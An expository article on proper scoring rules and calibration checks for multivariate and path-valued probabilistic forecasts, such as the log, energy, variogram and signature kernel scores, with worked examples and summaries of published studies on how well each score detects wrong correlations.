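Evaluators often report both scores because the two weigh errors differently. The R package scoringutils does so by default, according to its *Scoring multivariate forecasts*. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also treats disagreement between the two scores as evidence about a model's dependence structure.

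Zhou and colleagues' models simulate how a driver follows the car ahead, and each run produces the full path of the distance between the two cars. One model adds random noise to the driver's acceleration, independently at each moment. The researchers propose fitting its parameters once with the energy score and once with the variogram score at p = 0.5. They argue that if the estimates differ, the assumption of independent noise is probably wrong, because real disturbances that last several seconds change how the distance moves over time without necessarily changing its spread.

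The study used 109 recorded drives by 11 people, all following an automated car that repeated the same speed programme. It fitted the model with four calibration methods, leaving out one drive at a time, and scored the forecasts for the missing drive. The energy score and the variogram score ranked the four methods in the same order. Average energy scores ranged from 60.11 to 71.67, and average variogram scores from 610.84 to 799.68. Across the 44 combinations of driver and method, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.71.

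But the model's dependence over time was clearly wrong. In the real drives, the acceleration that the model's deterministic component didn't explain had a correlation of 0.569 with its value five seconds later, compared with 0.219 in the model's simulations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement between the scores is only a weak diagnostic.

The agreement is unsurprising because the forecasts differed mainly in spread, and both scores penalise too little spread. All four methods fitted the same model with the same independent noise, and the spread of their forecasts ranged from almost none to about three quarters of that in the real drives. None of the methods included more persistent disturbances, so the ranking could not show whether either score would have rated such a model better.

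The energy score and the variogram score can favour different forecasts even when the dependence is right, because a bias shared by all time steps worsens the energy score but leaves the variogram score unchanged. Checking the means and the spread first rules out the simplest explanations for a disagreement. The autocorrelation of the residuals, which exposed the problem here, is a more direct test of whether disturbances last long enough.

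## The log score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score

The energy and variogram scores need only sample paths, but the log score needs the forecast's joint probability density, which many models do not provide. When the density is available, the log score responds to any error in the dependence, and more strongly than the energy score does.

### The log score of a joint density

If a forecast P has the joint density f, its log score for the outcome y is

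LogS(P, y) = −log f(y).

A forecast gets a good log score if it gave a high density to the combination of values that occurred. With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats, and a forecast that scores 1 nat better than another gave the outcome about 2.7 times the density.

If the true density is q, the forecast's expected log score exceeds that of the true distribution by the average of log q(Y) − log f(Y), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the log score is strictly proper. In the running example, the divergence equals −½ log(1 − ρ²) = −½ log 0.36, or 0.51 nats.

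A bias of 0.96 standard deviations in both means would incur that same penalty, as would standard deviations that are 83% too large. For the energy score, the equivalent errors were only 0.25 standard deviations and 37%. A forecast with the right correlation but both means 0.3 too high loses only 0.05 nats, so the log score ranks it well above the independent forecast. The energy score ranked the independent forecast higher, although the biased forecast was better for the operator's reserve.

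The log score also avoids two causes of the energy score's small penalties. Adding an unrelated variable with a variance of 100 leaves the gap at 0.51 nats, because that variable contributes equally to both forecasts' scores. The gap grows with forecast length. For an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, a forecast that treats the hours as independent scores 0.51 nats worse over two hours and 11.7 nats worse over 24.

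### The marginal part and the dependence part

By Sklar's theorem, a joint density is the product of the marginal densities and the density c of the copula. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* sets out:

−log f(y) = −log c(F₁(y₁), F₂(y₂)) − log f₁(y₁) − log f₂(y₂).

The last two terms are the log scores of the marginals, which are identical for the two forecasts in the running example, so the whole gap between the forecasts' scores comes from the copula term. The independent forecast has a copula density of 1 everywhere, so its copula term is always 0. The true forecast's copula term is −0.96 when both quantities are one standard deviation above their means, and +3.49 when one is one standard deviation above and the other is one standard deviation below. The second kind of outcome is rare at a correlation of 0.8, and the term averages −0.51.

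The copula term uses the forecast's own marginals to convert outcomes into ranks, so wrong marginals distort it too. It is reliable for comparing forecasts only if they share the same correct marginals.

### The log score as a yardstick

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether the outcomes come from the forecast P, with density f, or from the true distribution Q, with density q. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 identifies the most powerful test for any given false-alarm rate. This test multiplies the density ratios q(y)/f(y) over all outcomes and rejects P if the product is large enough. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the differences in log score between P and Q. Marcotte and colleagues therefore use the log score as their benchmark, setting the size of each simulated error so that the log score detects it with 80% power.

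In the running example, the likelihood ratio test needs 6 cases for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, and no other test of P against Q needs fewer. A Diebold–Mariano test on the same log scores needs about 15. It needs more because its threshold is set as if the average score difference were 0, when the average would be −1.27 nats if the independent forecast were correct. The lemma does not apply to the Diebold–Mariano test, so another score can sometimes need fewer cases than the log score in that test. For example, the CRPS of the difference Y₁ − Y₂ needs only about 12.

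The lemma also assumes that one of the two distributions is true. When every candidate is wrong, the log score ranks highest the one nearest the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Financial density forecasts* (2018) notes. That candidate may not be the best one for a particular decision.

### Missing densities and outliers

Even models that generate sample paths often have no usable formula for their joint density. An evaluator can estimate the density by placing a smooth bump on each path and averaging the bumps. Ziel and Berk warn that such approximations deteriorate in higher dimensions and that the results depend heavily on the method. Even the closest path can be far from the outcome. If 24 hourly values are independent and standard normal, the closest of 100 paths is typically almost five units from the outcome, about as far as the centre of the distribution is. Narrow bumps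 then give the outcome a density of almost zero, and wide ones blur the dependence between values.

Another drawback is that the log score penalizes outliers heavily. For a normal forecast, the penalty grows with the square of the error. An outcome 10 standard deviations from the mean has a log score of 50.9 and a CRPS of 9.4. If the forecast gave the outcome a density of zero, the log score is infinite.

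Under a joint forecast, an outcome can be an outlier even though each value is fairly ordinary. Suppose a faulty sensor produces the values 2 and −2 in the running example. The true forecast then scores 15.5 nats worse than the independent one, which cancels the advantage it gains, on average, over 30 cases. A few bad readings can therefore make a forecast with strong, correct dependence look worse than one with none. If the reading is real, the large penalty may be appropriate, because the forecast gave almost no probability to a possible event.

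The same property affects training. Roordink and Hess point out that models trained by maximum likelihood, which minimises the log score, sometimes overestimate variance badly. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) describes CRPS as often more robust when the model is misspecified. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) attributes the recent popularity of CRPS partly to known problems with the log score. However, developers who switch to CRPS averaged over variables gain this robustness but lose all sensitivity to dependence.

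### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

The Dawid–Sebastiani score replaces the density with the forecast's mean vector μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂:

DS(P, y) = log det Σ̂ + (y − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (y − μ̂).

The determinant measures how spread out the forecast distribution is. The other term is the squared distance between the outcome and the mean, relative to the forecast's spread in each direction. An error of 1 counts four times as much in a direction where the forecast standard deviation is 0.5 as in a direction where the standard deviation is 1.

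For a normal forecast with d components, the log score equals ½ DS + (d/2) log 2π, so the two scores rank normal forecasts identically. In the running example, the expected Dawid–Sebastiani score is 0.98 for the truth and 2.00 for the independent forecast. The excess of 1.02 is twice the log score's excess of 0.51. This is an increase of 104%, against 22% for the log score, but both scores need the same 15 cases to distinguish the two forecasts.

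The Dawid–Sebastiani score is also proper for other distributions, but not strictly proper, because forecasts with the same means and covariances always tie. Suppose two standard normal prices have a correlation of 0.8 on half of all days and −0.8 on the other half, and nobody knows in advance which kind of day it will be. Their overall correlation is 0, so the Dawid–Sebastiani score gives the true forecast and a forecast of independence the same expected score. The log score penalises the independent forecast by about 0.20 nats. The Dawid–Sebastiani score also failed on Marcotte and colleagues' mixture distributions, which differ in more than their covariances.

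### Small ensembles

With an ensemble, the evaluator must estimate Σ̂ from the sample paths and then invert it. A set of n paths varies in at most n − 1 directions, so if the forecast has n or more components, Σ̂ has determinant zero and no inverse.

A few more paths than components are not enough either. Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, calculated the bias that a finite ensemble causes for normal forecasts. If n members are drawn from the true distribution of p components, the expected log score is too high by about p(p + 3)/(4n) when n is large. For 10 paths in the running example, the exact bias is 0.47 nats, almost as much as the penalty for ignoring the correlation. For 24 hourly values and 100 paths, it is 2.6 nats.

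The problem remains even when every forecast uses the same ensemble size. Estimation error inflates the distance term by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − p − 2), which is 1.5 for 10 paths and two components. An ensemble whose variances are 50% too large then gets the best expected score.

Leutbecher and Baran's fair log score reverses both effects. With m as the ensemble mean and S as the sample covariance matrix, it is

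(p/2) log 2π + ½ log det S + (n − p − 2)/(2(n − 1)) × (y − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m) − b(n, p),

where b(n, p) is a known constant that depends only on the ensemble size and the number of components. For normal ensembles with n > p + 2, its expected value equals the log score of the underlying distribution.

They tested the correction on 91 forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using ensembles of 8 to 100 members. For temperature at four neighbouring points, the uncorrected score was better for a six-day forecast with 100 members than for a two-day forecast with 12. The fair scores were nearly the same across ensemble sizes. For 12 wind components two days ahead, the correction reduced the difference in score between 16 and 100 members from 68.8 to 0.2. It worked slightly less well at longer lead times, when the ensembles were further from a normal distribution.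 The correction removes the bias of a small ensemble but not its noise.

### Regularised versions

The fair score does not help when the components outnumber the ensemble members. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) evaluated 50-member wind forecasts at 129 German stations. When components outnumbered members, it used a regularised Dawid–Sebastiani score that Wilks considered in 2020. This score estimates the inverse covariance matrix with the graphical lasso, which penalises large entries and sets many of them to zero. The estimate exists even with few members, but the score then evaluates a simplified version of the ensemble's dependence, which may omit weak links between stations. Lakatos set the penalty strength to 0.02 for all methods so that none could benefit from its own setting.

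One reference forecast had calibrated marginals but was not reordered to restore the dependence. Its wind forecasts were 9% worse than the strongest existing method on the energy score, 27% worse on the variogram score and 501% worse on the regularised score. The Diebold–Mariano statistics were about 103, 42 and 41 respectively, so the evidence that it was worse was strongest on the energy score, where the percentage difference was smallest.

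Lakatos describes this reference as assuming independence, but the results fit that description poorly. For pairs of wind and temperature values at the same station, the reference's average regularised score was 96, compared with 1 for the existing method with the same marginals. Ignoring a correlation could produce such a gap only if the true correlation were almost exactly 1. More likely, the quantiles stayed in sorted order, so the first sample contained the lowest value of every component and the last contained the highest. Such an ensemble implies almost perfect correlation, which makes the forecast variance of the differences tiny, and dividing by that variance gives very large penalties. The 501% is therefore better evidence of the score's response to excessive dependence than of its response to missing dependence.

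### MVG-CRPS

Zheng and Sun (2024), in *MVG-CRPS*, tried to combine the log score's sensitivity to correlation with the robustness of CRPS. Their score applies to multivariate normal forecasts and has three steps:

1. Decompose the forecast covariance matrix into perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) and the forecast variance λᵢ along each one.
2. Subtract the forecast mean from the outcome and measure the error vᵢ along each direction. According to the forecast, these errors are uncorrelated.
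3. Compute the CRPS of a normal forecast with mean 0 and variance λᵢ for each vᵢ, and add up the results.

This is still a sum of one-dimensional scores, but the forecast's covariance matrix determines the directions. For the true forecast in the running example, the directions are the total and the difference of the two quantities, each divided by √2, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The expected score is (√1.8 + √0.2)/√π = 1.009. A forecast with the wrong directions mixes the wide and narrow directions, which raises the sum of the standard deviations. Zheng and Sun use this to prove that the score is strictly proper among normal distributions.

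The independent forecast's expected score depends arbitrarily on which decomposition the software returns. The forecast's covariance matrix is the identity, so any pair of perpendicular directions is valid. If the software returns the original axes, the expected score is the ordinary summed CRPS of 1.128, an excess of 0.119. If it returns the total and the difference, the excess is 0.072. Exact ties between variances are rare in trained models, but two almost identical forecasts near a tie can still get noticeably different scores.

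Even with the smaller excess, detection takes only about 16 cases, much the same as for the log score, so the score remains sensitive to correlation. It is also far more robust, because the penalty grows linearly with large errors. The faulty reading of 2 and −2 worsens the true forecast's score by at most 0.4 relative to the independent one, which cancels its average advantage from about five or six cases instead of 30.

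Zheng and Sun trained two models, a recurrent network called GPVar and a transformer, on 13 datasets with each of three losses: MVG-CRPS, the log score and the energy score. Training with MVG-CRPS gave a better CRPS-Sum than training with the log score on 12 datasets for GPVar and 11 for the transformer. On electricity data, GPVar's CRPS-Sum was 0.025 with MVG-CRPS, 0.042 with the log score and 0.062 with the energy score. Training took 23 minutes with MVG-CRPS, 67 with the log score and 782 with the energy score. The energy score was slow because it needs new samples at every training step, whereas MVG-CRPS has an exact formula.

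These results support the claim of robustness better than any claim about dependence. CRPS-Sum also rewards better marginals. Two of the 13 datasets contain only one series, so they have no correlation between series to learn, yet MVG-CRPS beat the log score on both with both models. Zheng and Sun did not shuffle the forecasts to separate the effect of better marginals from that of better dependence.

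The method works only for normal forecasts, though Zheng and Sun suggest extending it with copulas. The computation needed for the decomposition grows with the cube of the number of components, so they trained on random subsets of 20 series at a time. A simplified covariance structure can avoid much of this computation for the log score, but not for MVG-CRPS.

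## Scores and checks for copulas and whole paths

Most scores that respond to dependence also respond to errors in the marginals, so a bad score does not show whether the dependence or the marginals are wrong. Ziel and Berk therefore propose removing the marginals and scoring only the copula.

### The marginal-copula score

To remove the marginals, the evaluator replaces each value with its probability level, the share of the marginal distribution that lies below it. In the running example, the outcome (1, −1) becomes (0.84, 0.16). The evaluator converts the sample paths the same way, which for an ensemble means replacing values with ranks, and then compares the converted outcome with the converted paths using an ordinary multivariate score. Using the energy score gives the copula energy score, which is strictly proper for the copula. Ziel and Berk also define a copula variogram score, which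 is proper but not strictly proper.

A copula score does not evaluate the marginals, so they multiply it by a weighted sum of CRPS values:

MCS = CS(C, u) × (a₁ CRPS(F₁, y₁) + … + a_d CRPS(F_d, y_d)).

Here C is the forecast copula, u is the converted outcome and the weights a are positive. Adding the CRPS and the copula score would make the balance between them depend on units, because converting the data from kilowatts to megawatts changes the CRPS but not the copula score.

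They prove that the combined score is strictly proper if both parts are strictly proper and all marginals are continuous. Only the right marginals minimize the expected CRPS sum, and only the right copula minimizes the expected copula score. Both are positive, so only the right joint distribution minimizes their product. If a marginal has jumps, as rainfall's does at zero, several copulas can fit the same joint distribution, and the score is proper but not strictly proper.

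This argument concerns the product of two expected scores, which differs from the expected product because both scores depend on the same outcome. A plain average of the products would give extra weight to extreme outcomes, which have high copula energy scores, so a forecaster could gain by making the marginals too wide. To prevent this, Ziel and Berk subtract the covariance between the two scores over the test period, so the corrected score describes a whole test set, not a single forecast.

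### Unknown marginals

The theorem applies when outcomes are converted to probability levels with the true marginals, which nobody knows in practice. An evaluator who uses the forecast's own marginals instead can reward the wrong forecast. If those marginals are too wide, the outcomes' probability levels cluster around 0.5, where they are close to most of the converted paths. The table shows approximate values for the running example, without the scaling constants that Ziel and Berk add.

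| Forecast | Expected copula energy score |
|---|---|
| Truth | 0.25 |
| Independent, correct marginals | 0.26 |
| Independent, both standard deviations twice too large | 0.18 |

The last forecast has the best score even though it is wrong about both the marginals and the dependence. Ziel and Berk conclude that the unadjusted score can compare only forecasts with the same marginals, and they consider this far from what practitioners need.

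To repair this, they rank the outcomes' N probability levels for each time step across the whole test period, and replace the level of rank R with (2R − 1)/(2N). With four test cases, the new levels are always 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 in some order, so pushing them towards the middle can no longer improve a forecast's score. In the running example, doubling the standard deviation leaves the order of the levels unchanged, so the adjusted levels are the same as with correct marginals.

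The repair is less reliable when the errors change from day to day. Suppose two standard normal quantities are independent and the forecast treats them as independent, but both of its means are 1 too high on half of all days and 1 too low on the rest. Both probability levels then tend to be low on days when the means are too high, and high on the other days. Ranking the levels over the whole period preserves this pattern, so the copula score penalises a correct copula for an error in the means.

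### Simulations and the airline example

The combined score had smaller Diebold–Mariano statistics than the energy score. For the six equally unlikely wrong forecasts in Ziel and Berk's second experiment, they averaged between about 2 and 5, against 3 to 8 for the energy score. When only the dependence is wrong, multiplying by CRPS adds noise but no information. The combined score still looks more sensitive in percentage terms. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, it rose by about 12%, against 5% for the energy score.

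The copula energy score on its own was about as good as the energy score at detecting wrong correlations, and the copula variogram score was better than the ordinary variogram score. In the shower example with nine hours instead of three, the combined score could not distinguish the true forecast from the one with independent peaks, but the energy score could. Ziel and Berk suspect that even their largest ensemble was too small to cover nine dimensions.

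Their real-data example is much more favourable. They fitted three autoregressive models to monthly airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960 and forecast 12 months ahead from 19 starting points, with 65,536 paths each time. Each model came in three versions with nearly the same marginals. In the first, the random errors were independent from month to month. In the second, successive errors always moved together, and in the third they always moved in opposite directions. The table compares the first two versions of the model with 12 lags.

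| Score | Independent errors | Errors move together | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 28.28 | 28.32 | 2.5 |
| Energy | 120.8 | 197.3 | 26.5 |
| Copula energy | 0.114 | 0.304 | 131 |
| CRPS × copula energy | 3.23 | 8.62 | 22.5 |

The copula energy score separates the two versions by far the most clearly. However, neighbouring forecast windows share eight of their twelve months, so all these statistics probably overstate the evidence. The dependence errors are also extreme. The three models with independent errors had copula energy scores of 0.1142, 0.1144 and 0.1146, which did not differ significantly.

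The variogram score did worse on the same data. It was significantly better for a model whose errors always alternate than for the 12-lag model with independent errors, although the alternating model had a much worse CRPS. Ziel and Berk therefore recommend always pairing a score that is proper but not strictly proper with a strictly proper one.

### What a path signature records

Neither the copula scores nor the energy score depends on the order of the time steps. Rearranging the hours of the day in the same way in every path and in the outcome leaves the energy score unchanged. The signature kernel score does depend on the order. *Non-adversarial training of Neural SDEs with signature kernel scores* (2023) introduced it for training models of random paths in continuous time, and *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025) applied it to weather forecasts.

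The signature of a path is an infinite list of numbers. The first number is always 1, and next come the total changes in each variable. After these, for every ordered pair of variables i and j, comes

S_ij = ∫ (X_i(t) − X_i(0)) dX_j(t),

which measures how far variable i has already moved while variable j is moving. Suppose two variables both rise from 0 to 1. If the first rises before the second, S₁₂ is 1 and S₂₁ is 0. If the second rises first, the values are reversed, and if they rise together at the same rate, both are 0.5. The total changes are the same in all three cases, so only these later terms record the order. Further terms do the same for triples of variables and longer sequences.

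The full signature determines a path except for its starting level and how fast it unfolds. Comparing signatures alone would therefore not detect that a forecast is too warm by a constant amount or has the right movements at the wrong times. Dodson and Dutta fix this by starting every path at zero and adding time as an extra variable.

### From the signature to a score

The signature kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two paths by multiplying the matching terms of their signatures and adding the products. If the first variable rises before the second in both paths, the terms described so far give 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. If the variables rise in opposite orders in the two paths, the last product is 0 and the sum is 3.5.

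The terms go on for ever, but the complete sum is the solution of a partial differential equation, which software can solve without listing them. Dodson and Dutta first pass the values at each time through a radial basis function, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score is then

SK(P, y) = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, y),

where X and X′ are independent paths from the forecast. The second term rewards similarity to the outcome, and the first penalises paths that are too similar to each other. The structure is that of the energy score, with the signs reversed because a kernel measures similarity instead of distance. *NormFlowSDE* (2026) notes that the sample estimate is unbiased, so a model can train directly on it. Dodson and Dutta prove that the score is strictly proper for paths whose values lie within fixed bounds at fixed times,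 with straight lines between them.

### Weather tests

Dodson and Dutta tested the signature kernel score on WeatherBench 2, a public collection of weather forecasts, using a tenth of the forecast start times in 2020 and horizons of up to 15 days. In one comparison, Neural GCM, which combines physics with machine learning, did better than the ensemble of ECMWF's physics-based model on nearly every variable, whether measured by CRPS, squared error or the signature kernel score. The percentage differences were larger for the signature kernel score, especially over long paths.

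The other comparison was between FuXi, a machine learning model, and the mean of the ECMWF ensemble. For wind speed outside the tropics, FuXi had a worse squared error at long lead times but a better signature distance over long paths. Dodson and Dutta infer that FuXi's paths behaved more realistically even though its specific values were less accurate.

A simpler explanation is that the squared error for day 15 covers only that day, whereas the signature distance for a 15-day path covers all 15 days, so good early forecasts still count toward it. Dodson and Dutta give this explanation for another difference between the scores. FuXi and the ensemble mean are also both single paths, so this comparison doesn't test a forecast distribution. Dodson and Dutta also scored each band of latitude separately to weight the bands by area, which leaves out the dependence between latitudes.

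They also simulated fires spreading through vegetation. When a forecast used the wrong rate of vegetation growth, the signature kernel, energy and variogram scores and squared error all worsened in much the same way. When it made the fire spread too strongly, the signature kernel score worsened far more sharply than the others. When it made the spread too weak, the signature kernel score's curve flattened, because the fires died out and the paths became alike. Changing the spread also changes the marginals, so the experiment doesn't test dependence alone. It compared the shapes of the curves but didn't check how many outcomes each score would need to detect the error.

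The time needed to compute the score's kernel grows with the square of the path length unless a graphics processor can do enough of the work in parallel. Kernels simpler than the radial basis function produced exploding values, and Dodson and Dutta had to rescale the data by a factor for which they had no theoretical justification. They left out rainfall because its many zeros make the calculation harder.

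### Scoring two times at once

Zhang, Viktorov and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Training of Neural Stochastic Differential Equations by Matching Finite Dimensional Distributions*, avoid this cost by scoring only two times at once. They draw two random times t₁ and t₂, apply a strictly proper score to the joint forecast for those times, and average over all choices:

s̄(P, y) = E s(P(t₁, t₂), (y(t₁), y(t₂))).

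They prove that the average is strictly proper if the forecast and the truth are both continuous Markov processes. In a Markov process, the future depends on the past only through the present value, so each conditional density in the product that makes up the joint density reduces to p(y_t | y_{t−1}). This density involves only two times, so a forecast that is right for every pair of times is right for the whole path. Continuity is needed because an average over random times can miss errors at isolated times. If the paths are continuous, a forecast that is right for almost all pairs is right for the rest.

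Without the Markov property, a conditional density may depend on all the earlier values, and the distributions of pairs do not determine this dependence. For the machine that runs in either none or two of the three hours, the first two hours together determine the third, but no score for pairs can distinguish this machine from one that switches on and off at random. Normal distributions are an exception, because their means and pairwise covariances determine the whole distribution.

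Many real series are not Markov. Electricity demand, for example, depends on the same hour a day earlier as well as on the previous hour. Even the models that Zhang and colleagues train can produce output that is not Markov. Their output is a linear function of a Markov hidden state, and it need not be Markov if it has fewer dimensions than that state.

This method is faster because its computing time grows in proportion to the number of time steps instead of its square. On silver prices, models trained this way also compared well with models trained with the signature kernel. At the earliest of five test times, a 5% test rejected their marginals in 9.8% of cases, compared with 23.9% for the signature models. At the last test time, the rates were almost equal. These tests cover only the marginals, so they do not show which method learned the dependence better.

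### Multivariate rank histograms

Scores compare forecasts with each other, while a calibration check tests whether a single forecast is consistent with the outcomes. If an ensemble of M sample paths is right, the outcome behaves like one more path, so for a single quantity, its rank among the M sampled values is equally likely to be any number from 1 to M + 1. A histogram of the ranks over many cases should therefore be flat. A U shape means the forecast is too narrow, a hump means it is too wide, and a slope means it is biased.

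Paths have no natural order, so the evaluator first reduces each path, including the outcome, to one number and then ranks those numbers. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, show that almost any such number is valid. Four are in current use:

- **Average rank:** the mean of the path's ranks at the separate time steps and variables.
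- **Band depth:** a measure of how central those ranks are, which is low if many of them are extreme.
- **Energy rank:** the energy score that the ensemble would get if this path were the outcome.
- **Dependence rank:** a number that measures the dependence within the path itself.

In *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013) introduced the first two and tried them on temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport.

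The next table illustrates missing dependence in the running example with a large ensemble that treats the two quantities as independent. The table uses the absolute difference |Y₁ − Y₂| as a simple measure of dependence.

| Number ranked | Outcomes in lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ or Y₂ alone | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Average rank | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Energy rank | 15% | 17% | 12% |
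| Absolute difference | 22% | 18% | 0.02% |

The separate histograms are flat because the forecast's marginals are right. The average-rank histogram is U-shaped because both quantities are high or low together more often than the forecast implies. The histogram of the difference slopes steeply because the two quantities are almost never as far apart as the forecast implies. The energy-rank histogram is only slightly uneven.

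Marginals that are too narrow also produce a U shape, so the shape alone is not enough to identify the cause. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend several histograms, each based on a simple quantity that measures one aspect of the forecast.

### Flat histograms from wrong forecasts

A flat histogram shows only that the forecast has the right distribution, on average over the test cases, for the number ranked. The forecast can still have the wrong dependence. For example, suppose it correlates the first and third of three normal quantities instead of the first and second, the error that CRPS-Sum also failed to detect. The histogram for each quantity is flat. With a large ensemble, the average-rank and band-depth histograms are flat too, because average rank and band depth stay the same when two quantities swap places. A histogram of the difference between the first and second quantities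 would reveal the error.

Ties can also make a histogram flat. In an early proposal, Gneiting and colleagues (2008) ranked each path by how many others lie at or below it in every component. With 24 independent hours, the probability that one path lies below another at every hour is about 1 in 17 million. Nearly all paths then have the same count, and breaking the ties at random gives a flat histogram whatever the forecast.

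Flat histograms also do not show that a forecast is informative. A forecaster who ignores the current weather and issues the correct long-run joint distribution every day gets flat histograms of every kind.

Lakatos uses all four histograms and warns that a nearly uniform one does not imply overall calibration. In training, Lakatos also penalized uneven average-rank and band-depth histograms when choosing how to reorder an ensemble. The penalty improved the forecasts' covariances but could reduce the gains in other scores.

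### Tests based on scores

Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, use proper scores to build formal calibration tests. The tests compare the score a forecast gets with the scores it would get if it were right. The evaluator finds the latter by simulating outcomes from the forecast.

One version, the generalized Box transform test, ranks the real outcome's score among the scores of the artificial outcomes and tests whether the ranks are uniform over time. The other, the entropy test, subtracts the artificial outcomes' average score from the real outcome's score and tests whether the difference averages zero. A positive average means the forecaster is overconfident.

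The entropy test can completely miss an ignored correlation. In the running example, the log score of the independent forecast depends only on y₁² + y₂², which has expected value 2 whatever the correlation, so the real and artificial scores have the same average. With the energy score, the real average is slightly better than the artificial one, 0.868 against 0.886. The transform test can detect the error because it uses the whole distribution of the scores. Under the independent forecast, both scores rank outcomes by their distance from the centre, so both give the energy-rank row in the table above.

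Knüppel and colleagues simulated normally distributed outcomes in which every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.4, while the forecast had a correlation of 0.5. The table shows how often each test rejected the forecast at the 5% level with 200 outcomes.

| Test | 2 variables | 10 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 11% | 47% | 61% |
| Transform, energy score | 7% | 58% | 100% |
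| Transform, log score | 8% | 97% | 100% |
| Entropy, energy score | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Entropy, log score | 11% | 100% | 100% |

With two variables, no test has much power to detect such a small error. With many variables, the log score tests are the most powerful, but they need the forecast's density. The entropy test with the log score works here because the forecast assumes a correlation, so the log score weights errors by the inverse of the forecast covariance matrix. With 10 variables, the resulting squared distance averages 11.6 rather than the 10 implied by the forecast.

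Rejecting a forecast does not show which part of it is wrong. Knüppel and colleagues tested joint forecasts of US growth, inflation and interest rates from 1965 to 2019. The transform test rejected a model with constant parameters at every horizon, with p-values of 1.2% or less, while the entropy test never rejected it at the 5% level. Neither test rejected a model whose parameters change over time. That model lets both the variances and the correlations change, so the tests cannot show which of the two the constant model got wrong.

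## How often each score detects a wrong correlation

A score whose expected value changes with dependence can still miss a wrong correlation in a test set of ordinary size. Marcotte and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic measurements of how often this happens. They calculated the power of the log, energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores, and of CRPS averaged over all components, to detect each of 19 kinds of forecast error.

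### The power calculation

In the simulations the true distribution is known, so anyone can generate as many outcomes as they like. The calculation depends on three numbers: d, the number of values in each outcome (variables times time steps), m, the number of sample paths in each forecast, and n, the number of test windows. A test window is one forecast period together with what happened in it. The calculation has five steps:

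1. Draw an outcome y from the true distribution.
2. Draw m paths from the wrong forecast and m from the true distribution, score both sets on y, and subtract the true forecast's score from the wrong one's.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the differences.
4. Find the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the two forecasts were equally good, the average difference over n windows would be roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/√n, so it would exceed 1.645σ/√n in 5% of evaluations.
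5. Compute how often the average exceeds that threshold when its mean is μ. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function,

power = Φ(√n × μ/σ − 1.645).

For the log score in the running example, μ/σ is 0.64. Thirty windows give a power of 0.97, and seven give 0.52.

Marcotte and colleagues used 30 windows throughout, with d between 16 and 4,096 and up to 16,384 paths. The normal approximation worked well with 30 windows and was visibly off only for the 2% of experiments with the most extreme score differences. They define a score's region of reliability as the combinations of d, n and m for which it reaches a chosen power.

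### How large the errors are

Any score can detect a big enough error, so the results depend on the error sizes chosen. Marcotte and colleagues set the size of each error so that the log score, calculated from the exact densities, detects it with a power of 0.8. With 30 windows, that requires μ/σ = 0.454.

| Error in the forecast | Size with 16 values | Size with 4,096 values |
|---|---|---|
| One mean wrong (in standard deviations) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
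| All means wrong (in standard deviations) | 0.23 | 0.014 |
| Correlation missing between every pair | 0.21 | 0.0012 |
| Correlation missing within separate pairs | 0.31 | 0.020 |

For only two quantities, as in the running example, the missing correlation would have to be 0.68. The errors that affect every value shrink as d grows because each additional value adds evidence to the log score. A score whose power falls with d in these tests is therefore tested on smaller errors, so the results don't show that a correlation of 0.2 is harder to detect among 4,096 values than among 16.

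### Results for wrong correlations

The correlation tests all use normal distributions, and the forecast always has the correct means and variances. The tests use three correlation patterns. In the first, any two values have the same positive correlation. In the second, the correlations have equal size but alternate in sign. In the third, the values are split into separate pairs, and each value is correlated only with the other member of its pair. The forecast's error is either "missing", where the truth has the correlations but the forecast treats all values as independent, or "extra", where the forecast has the correlations but the true values are independent.

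Marcotte and colleagues took the highest power over all ensemble sizes for each score and each d, then averaged over d. The log score would get 0.80 in every row. The ranges for CRPS and the energy score cover two ways of estimating each.

| Error | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correlations missing | 0.08–0.09 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Equal correlations extra | 0.08–0.09 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
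| Alternating correlations missing | 0.08–0.09 | 0.20–0.27 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Alternating correlations extra | 0.09 | 0.16–0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Paired correlations missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Paired correlations extra | 0.08 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| One mean wrong | 0.74–0.75 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| All means wrong | 0.77–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The energy score detects wrong means about as often as the log score does. For correlation errors that the log score detects as often as those wrong means, the energy score's detection rate is at most a third of the log score's.

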